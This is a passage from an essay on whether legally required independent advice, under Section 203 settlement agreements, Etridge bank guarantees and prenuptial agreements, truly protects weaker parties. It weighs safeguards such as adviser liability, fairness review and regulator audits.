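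Defenders can also say that making the stronger party earn its legal protection gives it a reason to make sure the advice is real. Employers certainly have to word these agreements carefully. David Hinton, a university lecturer, took early retirement in 2003 under an agreement that listed 11 kinds of claim but left out the whistleblowing complaint his advisers had already raised. Although the agreement stated that it met the statutory conditions, the Court of Appeal let him pursue the complaint because a general waiver of all claims did not identify it. Naming each claim helps employees see what they are giving up.

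But someone buying advice for another person's benefit has little reason to buy more than the law requires. Before *Etridge*, the courts accepted a solicitor's letter, so banks asked for little more. Section 203 requires advice on terms and effect, and employers offer a few hundred pounds for it.

### Keeping the shield honest

| Safeguard | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser pays for bad advice | Compensation for a client who would otherwise have refused | Little for a client who would have signed anyway |
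| A court can review fairness despite the advice | Help for someone who understood but could not refuse | Neither side can be sure that the deal will stand |
| A regulator audits advisers | Finds bad advice without waiting for a complaint | Usually comes too late to stop the deal |
| The stronger party loses its shield if it knew the advice had failed | A reason to act on warning signs | A reason to avoid finding out |

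In theory, advisers should fear liability, since a firm charging £500 a client would need the fees from 134 clients to cover one award the size of Mrs Padden's. But many clients never complain, and few can face ten years of litigation. Section 203 also requires insurance only at the time of the advice. If the policy works like a pension adviser's, an employee who complains three years later could find that an adviser who complied with the law is no longer insured.

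Reviewing whether an agreement is fair protects people whom better advice would not help, as the High Court of Australia's review protected Ms Thorne. Such review suits prenuptial agreements, which may take effect decades after the couple sign. It suits settlements less well, because both sides give something up to end the dispute.

Audits help most when clients do not realise that the advice was poor. The SRA could see from solicitors' files how little advice had been recorded, whereas few employees would have known what was missing. Solicitors seldom challenge one another either. Only 14 of the 150 firms had ever challenged another firm about an unethical or unenforceable clause in an agreement containing confidentiality terms, and three had reported their concerns to the SRA. Penalties have also been mild. Legal Futures' *SRA takes action in 24 cases of alleged NDA misuse* lists 11 letters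 of advice, six warnings, six rebukes and one fine since January 2023, though not all of these cases concerned poor advice to employees.

Under *Etridge*, a bank proceeds at its own risk if it knows that the solicitor has not advised the wife properly, or knows facts that should have made this obvious. But the bank never sees the advice. A court could instead look at what the stronger party must know, such as how much it offered for the advice, how long it allowed and whom it recommended. An employer that offers £250 and one day for advice on a £50,000 settlement can hardly believe that anyone has assessed what the claim is worth.

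Section 203 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 does not require advice on the value of the claim, so Parliament would have to amend it to make such advice mandatory. Full advice would also cost too much in small cases, such as £2,000 for advice on a £3,000 settlement. Requiring it only above a threshold, like the £30,000 one for pension transfers, would avoid that problem, but employers might then make offers just below the threshold.

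None of the courts, regulators or scholars discussed here has applied this reasoning to an AI service that sends its users to a second AI.
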